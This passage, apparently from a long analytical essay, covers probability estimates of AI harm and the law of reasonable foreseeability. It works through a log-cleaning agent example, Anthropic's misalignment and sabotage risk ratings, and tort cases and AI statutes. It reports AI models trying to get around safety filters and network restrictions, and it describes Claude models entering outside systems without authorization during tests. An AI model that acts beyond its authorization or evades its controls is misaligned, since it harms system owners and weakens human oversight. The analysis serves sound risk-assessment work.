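The framework has the assessor consider four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (what it can reach and how people have set it up) and the areas of life it can affect. The assessor imagines each aspect at its strongest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. For the log-cleaning agent, the important aspect is affordances, specifically its access. An assessor who imagined the agent holding every password on the company's network would probably think of the billing database.

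The assessor traces a path forward from the property to the harm, and another backward from the harm to its possible causes. The assessor then divides the path into steps and gives each a probability, as in SaferAI's scenarios. Suppose the agent runs once a night for a year and produces 20 completions (single outputs of the model) per run.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to get past a restriction at least once | 0.5 | A developer's monitoring data |
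| It gets into the billing database | 0.02 | Guess |
| It deletes tables there | 0.1 | Guess |
| The company can't restore them | 0.2 | Guess |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored completions. At that rate, 7,300 completions a year would include at most 0.73 attempts on average, or about a 50 percent chance of at least one. The true figure could be lower because 1 in 10,000 is a ceiling, or higher because a monitor misses some attempts and another company's work may prompt more of them.

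The product of the four steps is 0.0002, which is LL-5. But a $3 million loss doesn't reach severity level 1, so one customer's mishap is too small for the severity scale. For a vendor with 1,000 such customers, four losses in a year would cost $12 million, which is enough to be on the scale. The vendor should expect 0.2 losses a year, and if the losses are independent, the chance of four or more is about 1 in 18,000. That is LL-4, and the matrix gives a risk level of 1.

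But all the customers use the same model version. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that this year's version has a behavior that makes every customer's risk 25 times as high, and that otherwise the risk is about half the earlier estimate. The average is still 0.0002 per customer, but the chance of four or more losses is now about 1.5 percent, which is LL-7, and the risk level is 4. The workbook's list of ways harm can spread includes correlation between systems, so an assessor who uses the list has a reason to check for this.

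The assessor records the steps in a log, along with the key assumptions, the quality of the evidence, known biases and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. The log also records the system's version, the assessor's level of access to it and the range of versions the assessment covers. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and adopt the highest well-supported estimate.

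The final summary shows the highest risk level in each group, so it can understate the total risk. If a system has 50 independent scenarios with a probability of 0.005 each, every scenario is rated LL-6, but the chance that at least one happens is about 22 percent, which is LL-8. A second output counts the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, so a careful reader could notice the problem there.

Jackson and colleagues call this approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, so the endorsement is not independent. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that another team might not reproduce the estimates. Even a band that covers a factor of ten can be too precise. The middle half of forecasts in the outbreak survey spanned a factor of 200, so a single band would have hidden most of the forecasters' disagreement.

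### How much the assessor knew

The agent's 0.0002 and the gas valve's failure rate are both probabilities, but the first rests on three guesses and the second on 10 million hours of operation. The risk researcher Terje Aven argues that a probability should come with a statement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. In 2009 he and Roger Flage proposed judging this by whether the assumptions are reasonable, there are enough reliable data, experts agree, and the phenomenon is well understood. Knowledge is strong if all four answers are favorable, and weak if at least one is clearly unfavorable. The knowledge behind the agent's 0.0002 would be rated weak because of the data alone.

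The strength of knowledge determines how far new evidence should move an estimate. If an assessor's estimate *g* is worth as much as *w* past uses, the updated estimate is

(*g* × *w* + new failures) ÷ (*w* + new uses).

Suppose an engineer and an AI assessor both estimate a failure probability of 0.001 per use. The engineer's estimate comes from 10,000 recorded uses, and the AI assessor's is a guess with about as much weight as one recorded use. Each system then fails once in its next ten uses. The engineer's estimate rises to 0.0011 and remains "occasional". The AI assessor's rises to 0.091 and moves into "probable". Anyone who saw only the original 0.001 couldn't have known which estimate was likely to change.

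A full probability distribution can reflect the quality of the evidence, since a weak guess would have a wide distribution, but somebody has to supply it. It also depends on the assessor's assumptions and can't capture doubt about whether the list of steps is complete. In practice, the risk matrix has room for only one likelihood. The workbook records the quality of the evidence in its log, but a band gets the same risk level whether it is based on guesses or thousands of tests.

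### Ranges and empty boxes

For the vendor's possible loss of $10 million or more, the assessor could fill the box in three ways.

| Entry | Risk level | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| LL-4, weak knowledge | 1 | The best guess, and a warning that it may move a lot |
| LL-4 to LL-7 | 1 to 4 | How much the answer depends on whether customers' losses are linked |
| Cannot be estimated | None | That the assessor declined to give a figure |

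The range is the best entry here because each end comes from a stated assumption, and someone could investigate which assumption is closer to the truth. A range is less useful if the assessor has widened it only to avoid being wrong, as with LL-1 to LL-8, which would be consistent with almost any outcome.

Even when there are no data, an assessor can usually exclude some probabilities, since a few confirmed incidents may rule out the lowest bands. An entry of "cannot be estimated" keeps a guess from being mistaken for a measurement, but read literally, it allows every probability from zero to one.

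Leaving a likelihood blank can also make a system look safer, because the workbook converts only completed scenarios into risk levels, so a scenario without a likelihood can't raise the highest level in the summary. An organization that permits blanks should therefore decide in advance how to treat them. It could give the hazard the highest likelihood category until somebody provides evidence for a lower one, which is close to the "cannot rule out" rule for capabilities.

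### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, will contribute to a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and the company has since issued others in separate risk reports and system cards.

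| Date | Subject of the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Unchanged from Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
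| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | The company's models as a group | Low |

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic defined the event fairly clearly as autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, excluding cases in which people's deliberate harmful acts play a central part. According to the Opus 5 card, the company worries most about systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing.

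The unit being rated changes from row to row. A system card rates one model, while a risk report covers all the company's models at the time. The August report covered models up to 15 July, before Opus 5 came out. The July card's "very low" and the August report's "low" can both be right, because a group of models poses at least as much risk as any one model in it.

None of these phrases contains a period, so the same word could cover a month or a decade.

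The rating "very low" also stayed the same while the risk rose. If it meant any yearly probability below 1 in 1,000, the risk could have grown a hundredfold, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, without changing the rating. Anthropic partly made up for this by adding "higher than for earlier models", but a reader still can't tell how much higher.

### The reasons behind the words

The reasons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February include experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models, and tests of the model before release. Later ratings rely heavily on comparison with other models. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic's *System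 Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 makes a similar comparison with Mythos Preview, and its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 makes one with the company's more capable models.

Rating a model by comparison with an earlier one is reasonable when the two are similar, but an error in the first rating carries over to every rating that depends on it. When it rated Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but warned that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

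Bowman and colleagues published their report with two reviews, one by colleagues inside Anthropic and one by METR. METR later examined a different part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding concerns the strength of knowledge behind the rating, which could still be correct. It doesn't extend to the misalignment rating, which rests on other evidence.

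Time without a disaster also does little to narrow the estimate of its likelihood. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the lack of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the rise in risk as models become more capable. The arithmetic supports him, since three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly probabilities above 63 percent.

### Agents that reached outside systems

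In the summer of 2026, models under test entered systems without authorization. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported three such cases on 30 July, in which Claude models entered real computer systems after a configuration error in an outside contractor's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during AISI's security tests, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full ability.

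These incidents don't contradict the "very low" rating, because Anthropic had rated a different event. None of them was a catastrophe, and customers normally use the models with safeguards on. But the incidents are relevant to earlier steps that could lead to a catastrophe, because they show that a model may act outside its authorization and that the barriers around it can fail.

How much they should change the rating depends on what the assessor had assumed about those steps. Suppose an assessor had written, for one year:

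| Step | Before the incidents | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes a dangerous unauthorized action | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The controls around it fail | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| A catastrophe follows | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All three | 1 in 5 million (LL-2) | 1 in 250,000 (LL-3) |

The incidents raise this estimate twentyfold, which moves it up one band. An assessor who had already put the chance of a control failure at 0.2 would have no reason to change anything. Without the list of steps, an outsider can't tell whether the incidents surprised the company or matched what it already believed.

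Anthropic's August risk report did raise the company's overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also said it did not plan to release a stronger internal model, called Model 2, but that it was not slowing development broadly. At the end of August, it was still analyzing the incidents in depth.

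Anthropic was not obliged to disclose all of this. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first skeptical of the company's periodic reports but now thinks they reveal a good deal, including some alarming mistakes. A company that publishes its errors gives critics more material than one that publishes only a reassuring rating, and it would be a pity if this made it look less safe by comparison.

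### An entry that later facts can prove wrong

An assessor can make an entry checkable by filling in six fields. For the vendor's log-cleaning agent they might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes records outside its storage area and the customer can't restore them |
| Unit | One customer with one run a night |
| Version | The present weights, prompt, tools and filters, and no later version |
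| Period | One year from the first day of service |
| Evidence | 0.0002, or LL-5, from monitoring data for one step and guesses for three; weak knowledge |
| Trigger for revision | Any change of version or tools, or four unauthorized database entries in a month across all customers |

The version field needs to include the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, so a rating for one may not hold for the other. The field should also list which later models the rating covers. Anthropic's pilot report (2025) stated that its conclusions applied to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and described the conditions a future model would have to meet.

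With these fields, the vendor can test the entry against its 1,000 customers. At the top of LL-5, the vendor would expect one loss in the year, and the chance of four or more would be about 2 percent. If four customers lose their records, the band was almost certainly too low. A year with no losses would show much less, because that result is likely in LL-5 and in every band below it.

The earlier steps can be checked sooner. The estimate implies that the agent will get into about 10 customers' billing databases a year, or slightly fewer than one a month. If that is right, four or more in one month should happen only about once in eight years. A vendor that logs these entries could discover a bad estimate within weeks, possibly before anyone loses a record.

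The same approach would work for a catastrophe, where a developer can't wait for the event itself to test its rating. A developer that rates the yearly risk as "very low" could also state how many cases of unauthorized access to outside systems it expects during testing, and commit to revising the rating if there are more. If Anthropic had written "at most one" beside its rating, it would have had to revise the rating on 30 July, when it reported three cases.

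## Reasonable foreseeability in law

If the log-cleaning agent destroys a customer's billing records and the customer sues, the judge will usually ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, not which likelihood category the vendor assigned. Harm is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the vendor's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Judges apply this standard without failure counts, and lawmakers have written it into the main AI statutes in Europe and California. It works fairly well for deciding which hazards a company has to consider. Deciding how much the company must do about each one requires at least a rough probability, so the company still has to estimate how likely a novel failure is.

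### Which harms count as foreseeable

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting carelessly, and that the carelessness caused a harm within the scope of its liability. Foreseeability can come up at each stage. (A business customer's claim over lost records would often turn on its contract instead. Negligence matters most for physical injuries and for people who have no contract with the vendor.)

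The best-known American case on duty of care is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train, and the passenger dropped a package that contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales at the far end of the platform, and the scales injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled for the railroad because nothing about the package had warned the guard that she was in danger. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of tort law many judges follow, now advises courts to presume a duty whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and to consider foreseeability later. Not every state has accepted this advice.

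At the scope stage, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but its exact course need not be. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapor exploded and severely burned him. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough.

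A year later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, because the heat had changed the cover in a way nobody then knew was possible. The danger of burns from a splash was well known, but the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, so the employer was not liable.

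The two results depend heavily on how broadly the judges described the harm. "The agent deletes data without authority" is plainly foreseeable to anyone who sells such an agent, but "the agent finds a password in a configuration file and empties the billing tables to free up space" is much less foreseeable. Engineers also have to choose how broadly to describe failures when they sort them into kinds, and no rule sets the right level of detail in either field. Since *Hughes*, courts have usually described the harm fairly broadly, which helps the person suing.

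### When a foreseeable harm requires a precaution

A harm can be foreseeable and still too unlikely to require any precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of the ground and hit a woman in the road. Players had hit balls that far about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords accepted that such an injury was foreseeable but held that a reasonable club could ignore so small a risk.

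A small risk can also be enough for liability. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), a ship's crew let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it later caught fire and damaged other vessels. Although such oil is hard to ignite on water, the Privy Council held the ship's operators liable because the crew had no good reason to let the oil escape and could have stopped it at no cost.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this comparison into algebra, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the loss times its size:

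*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a developer could prevent a $1 billion loss by spending $1 million. The precaution is required if *P*, the probability of the loss, is greater than 1 in 1,000 ($1 million ÷ $1 billion).

| Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Is the $1 million precaution required? | Category on the military scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | No | Remote |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | Break-even | Occasional |
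| 1 in 100 | $10 million | Yes | Probable |

The break-even point happens to be the border between "remote" and "occasional", so an engineer who can't choose between those two categories can't say whether leaving out the precaution would be negligent.

The simple formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it only halves the risk, the chance of the loss must exceed 1 in 500. The formula's result also depends on the unit of exposure. The earlier estimate for the log-cleaning agent was a 0.0002 chance per customer per year of losing $3 million. That is an expected loss of $600 a year, so no customer would need to pay a reviewer $5,000 a year to prevent it. For a vendor with 1,000 such customers, the expected loss is $600,000 a year, so the vendor would clearly need a shared permission check that costs $100,000 and stops most of these losses.

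American trial judges rarely ask jurors to do this calculation. They usually tell jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, which doesn't require stating a probability. Lawyers can still argue about the probability, and expert estimates like those in the previous sections may be part of the evidence. If four specialists give estimates ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20, each side can cite one that supports its case.

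### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU AI Act, defines risk in the usual engineering way, by probability and severity, but gives no unit of exposure or time period. It also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. That would include a user asking the log-cleaning agent to tidy a different server, or another company's agent sending it instructions.

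Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider has to

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
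- evaluate other risks that show up in data from the system's use after sale;
- adopt measures that leave an acceptable residual risk, both for each hazard and overall.

This applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or the technical information it supplies. The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance.

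Foreseeability in Article 9 therefore determines which risks the provider must list and estimate. A provider of hiring software might foresee that the system will rank people with foreign degrees too low. It could set a limit of two percentage points on the difference in error rates between them and other applicants, and test the software on 5,000 past applications. If nobody foresees a problem with applicants who have changed their names, the provider will set no threshold for it and will learn about it only from complaints or monitoring after sale. Neither article specifies how low a probability must be for the residual risk to be acceptable.

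What counts as reasonably foreseeable also depends on what careful companies do, but their practice isn't yet much of a guide for AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on prompts and connected tools, and that most organizations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for a storm loss because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug operators supplied them then.

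These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Operators of systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless the design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

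The Omnibus also adds a new version of the foreseeability test. From 2 December 2026, it bans the sale of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general system if its design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

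"Reproducible" is a useful addition because another tester can check it. But it doesn't measure frequency, since the 40-word prompt from the earlier example would also pass that check. The dispute in such a case would mostly be about whether the provider should have expected people to find the prompt. According to the preamble, adequate safeguards must prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable attempts at circumvention into account. So a regulator still has to judge likelihood to judge the safeguards.

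### Codes for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties in Europe. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting them. It concerns systemic risk, which the AI Act defines partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on matters such as public health and security.

A developer that signs the code commits to modeling and estimating each systemic risk. The estimate must cover both probability and severity, and may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. AI Frontiers considers this a major advance because most companies only compare test scores with capability thresholds and never estimate the risk itself. It probably is, but a company could apparently write "very low" and formally meet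 the requirement. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the estimate should draw on risk models, model evaluations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Jackson and colleagues object that the code calls for state-of-the-art methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those methods are.

One provision of the code requires signatories to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must give their assumptions. This is close to estimating *C*, the chance that a capability appears within a period. The code also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and calls for signatories to extrapolate from adoption rates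 and research trends when they identify risks.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

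The act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". A 1-in-a-million chance of a $2 billion loss has an expected cost of $2,000, and the text doesn't make clear whether that is material. The act also doesn't require developers to estimate the chance. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describe how it assesses them, and summarize the results when it releases a model. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

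New York's RAISE Act was narrower while it was still a bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening may well be foreseeable and material, but few people would call it probable. The bill's wording would therefore exclude most of the catastrophes that safety researchers worry about.

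### Is surprising AI behavior unforeseeable?

Legal scholars have argued for thirty years that learning machines might make the foreseeability test unworkable. In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow argued in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* that when many programs interact and adapt, nobody can trace a harm to a foreseeable cause. He proposed a registry that would certify AI agents, collect premiums and pay for damage the agents caused, without requiring proof of fault.

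Yavar Bathaee made a related argument about neural networks in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). If even a model's creator can't explain how it reaches decisions, the creator can't foresee what it will do, and a court that applied the usual tests strictly would find nobody responsible. Bathaee suggested relaxing the tests when a company lets an opaque model act on its own but keeping them unchanged when a model is transparent or only advises a person.

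Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is about people who rely on AI, such as doctors. A doctor may be unable to tell which of a system's recommendations is wrong, and so may not be able to guard against it. The patient could then be injured without anyone having been careless in the ordinary sense.

The best reply for harms caused by developers is that legal foreseeability depends on the kind of harm. A vendor can't predict which request will make its agent stray, but it can predict that some will. A company that knows its model behaves unpredictably, and gives it access to other people's records, knows it is creating a risk. This reply seems right for broad kinds of harm that resemble past ones. It is weaker for a case like *Doughty*, where the mechanism was unknown to science, and it doesn't help Selbst's doctor, who sees one recommendation at a time.

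Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability instead of negligence for some harms from advanced AI, so that the developer would pay even if it had been careful. Courts would no longer have to decide whether a particular precaution was worth its cost, but foreseeability would still matter. The American Law Institute's test for the most common form of strict liability requires a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" that remains despite reasonable care. The test also excludes activities in common use, which may now include running a chatbot.

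Weil also wants punitive damages in cases that could have ended far worse, since no company could pay for a catastrophe after the event. If a model's misbehavior does $1 million of harm and reveals that the developer ran a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, damages that reflected the risk would be $100 million. To set them, the jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, though strict liability had seemed to make such estimates unnecessary.

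### Rulings on chatbots

Courts have had few chances to decide whether harm from a chatbot was foreseeable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including negligence, and accepted that the complaint sufficiently alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so this was not a finding that the company should have anticipated the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided the question.

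The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known he was at risk. But these confidence scores estimate whether a message is about self-harm, not how likely the chatbot's replies are to contribute to a death.

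In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and listed misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT among the causes. An answer only sets out a defendant's arguments. Misuse and unforeseeable use are separate claims, because a company can foresee misuse, and under the EU's definition providers are expected to plan for some of it. Now that OpenAI has published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, it would find it harder to call such conversations unforeseeable in later cases.

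*Walters v. OpenAI* shows that a defendant can avoid liability even when the failure was foreseeable. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI knew that its model sometimes invents facts, and it warned users about this. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that Walters had not shown any failure of reasonable care, given the company's efforts to reduce such errors.

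### A failure predicted but never seen

Suppose researchers argue in a paper that agents will learn to change the dates on files to get around deletion rules. Nobody has yet seen an agent do this. A vendor's agent then does it and destroys a customer's records.

The vendor can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't read the paper. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products. The EU code also lists literature reviews among the ways signatories can gather information about a risk.

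Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro advised the EU's Court of Justice that a single isolated opinion can make a risk foreseeable if the manufacturer could have found it. He gave the example of a study beyond a manufacturer's reach, written by an academic in Manchuria and published only in Chinese in a local journal. AI researchers usually post their papers online in English within days, so few predictions about AI would be that hard to find.

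Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI failures because researchers have predicted almost all of them. Jackson and colleagues point to an MIT repository that catalogs a very large number of possible and observed AI risks, many of them overlapping. If a failure is foreseeable whenever someone has described it in print, courts cannot use the test to distinguish one hazard from another. A court could give more weight to a paper that demonstrates the mechanism in an experiment than to one that only speculates, but it would then be ranking predictions by likelihood, even if it did not call it that.

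The difficulty of the precaution can still settle many such cases. If the vendor could have stopped the agent from changing dates with one line in a permission file, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* suggests that even a prediction with little evidence behind it would be enough to require that precaution. Requiring the vendor to retrain the model would take much stronger evidence.

### A failure that a competitor disclosed last month

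If another company disclosed the same failure a month ago, the harm is no longer novel in the ordinary sense, and a vendor that deployed the same kind of agent afterwards would have great trouble calling it unforeseeable. The unauthorized intrusions that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 probably put every maker of similar agents in this position. Signatories of the EU code also commit to consider serious incidents and near misses with similar models, and to review their safety framework if these suggest that their own risks are unacceptable.

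The vendor may reply that its model is different from the competitor's. Ma faced the same question when deciding which valves to pool, and it has no settled answer for AI. A careful vendor could test this without settling the theory, by rebuilding the competitor's scenario and running its own agent through it a few hundred times.

Timing matters more if the vendor released its agent before the disclosure. Negligence depends on what the vendor should have known when it acted, so the disclosure doesn't make the earlier release careless. But the vendor still runs the service and can change it, unlike the maker of a valve sold years ago. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, takes this continuing control into account. A manufacturer whose defence relies on the limits of scientific knowledge must show that those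 limits lasted for as long as the product was under its control.

A vendor could restrict passwords within a day, but retraining and retesting might take more than a month. The disclosure also normally comes without exposure data, which makes it hard for the vendor to judge how urgent the repair is.

### Judging after the fact

Everyone in a courtroom knows the harm occurred, which makes it look more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. People told how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told, and they were largely unaware that this had influenced them.

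Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias on a legal question in 1995. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to guard against flooding, and about a quarter thought the risk justified the cost. They told another group that the city had not hired an operator and that a flood had followed. More than half of this group found the city negligent, on the same evidence about the risk. Warning people about hindsight made little difference.

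Novel AI failures seem especially prone to this effect. After the agent has used the stray password, the password looks like an obvious trap, and the thousand other odd items in the same folders no longer come to mind. A dated entry like the vendor's six-field record gives the court evidence of what the company believed beforehand and why. American courts also generally exclude evidence of later repairs offered to prove negligence, so a vendor can retrain its model after an accident without giving the other side evidence of fault.

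However, a written estimate can hurt the company that made it. In experiments that W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to treat a company more harshly if it had weighed the costs and risks before accepting a danger. A vendor that recorded an estimate of 0.0002 and decided against a precaution may look worse to a jury than one that never considered the risk, even though neither took the precaution.

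### Choosing not to test

A developer might conclude that it is safer not to know whether its model has a fault. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a certain fault, which, if present, has a 20 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm. A test that would certainly find the fault costs $1 million, and a repair costs $5 million.

Without a test, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $2 million. A repair costs $5 million, so the Hand formula doesn't require a developer that hasn't tested to make it. If the developer tests and finds the fault, the expected harm rises to $20 million and the formula requires the repair. Testing, and repairing only if the test finds the fault, costs $1 million + 0.1 × $5 million, or $1.5 million on average. That is less than the $2 million of expected harm, so a careful developer would test.

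| Developer's choice | Expected cost if courts consider only what it knew | Expected cost if courts assume it knew what a reasonable test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | Nothing | $2 million |
| Tests, and repairs if necessary | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Under the rule in the middle column, the developer saves $1.5 million by staying ignorant of the risk, which the public still bears. The last column is closer to actual law. *Borel* included a duty to test, and the American Law Institute's summary of product liability treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. Article 9 will require testing of high-risk systems before sale. Strict liability would also remove the advantage of ignorance, because the developer would pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk.

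Someone still has to decide which tests were reasonable. In the example, the test is worth its cost only if the chance of the fault is above 1 in 15. A court that blamed the developer for not testing would therefore implicitly assign a probability to a fault that nobody had found at the time, and it would do so after the harm, when the fault looks obvious.

Proof is harder still, because the injured person has to show what a test would have found, and by the time of the trial the developer may have replaced the model several times. If nobody kept the old weights, prompts and tools, no expert can run the missing test. A developer that avoided testing also has no test records for the other side to demand, unlike one that tested thoroughly.

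Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the test is hard to meet. Where a claim requires actual knowledge, the US Supreme Court's test, from a 2011 patent case, treats a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a dangerous fault, and prefers not to find out, would probably not meet this test.
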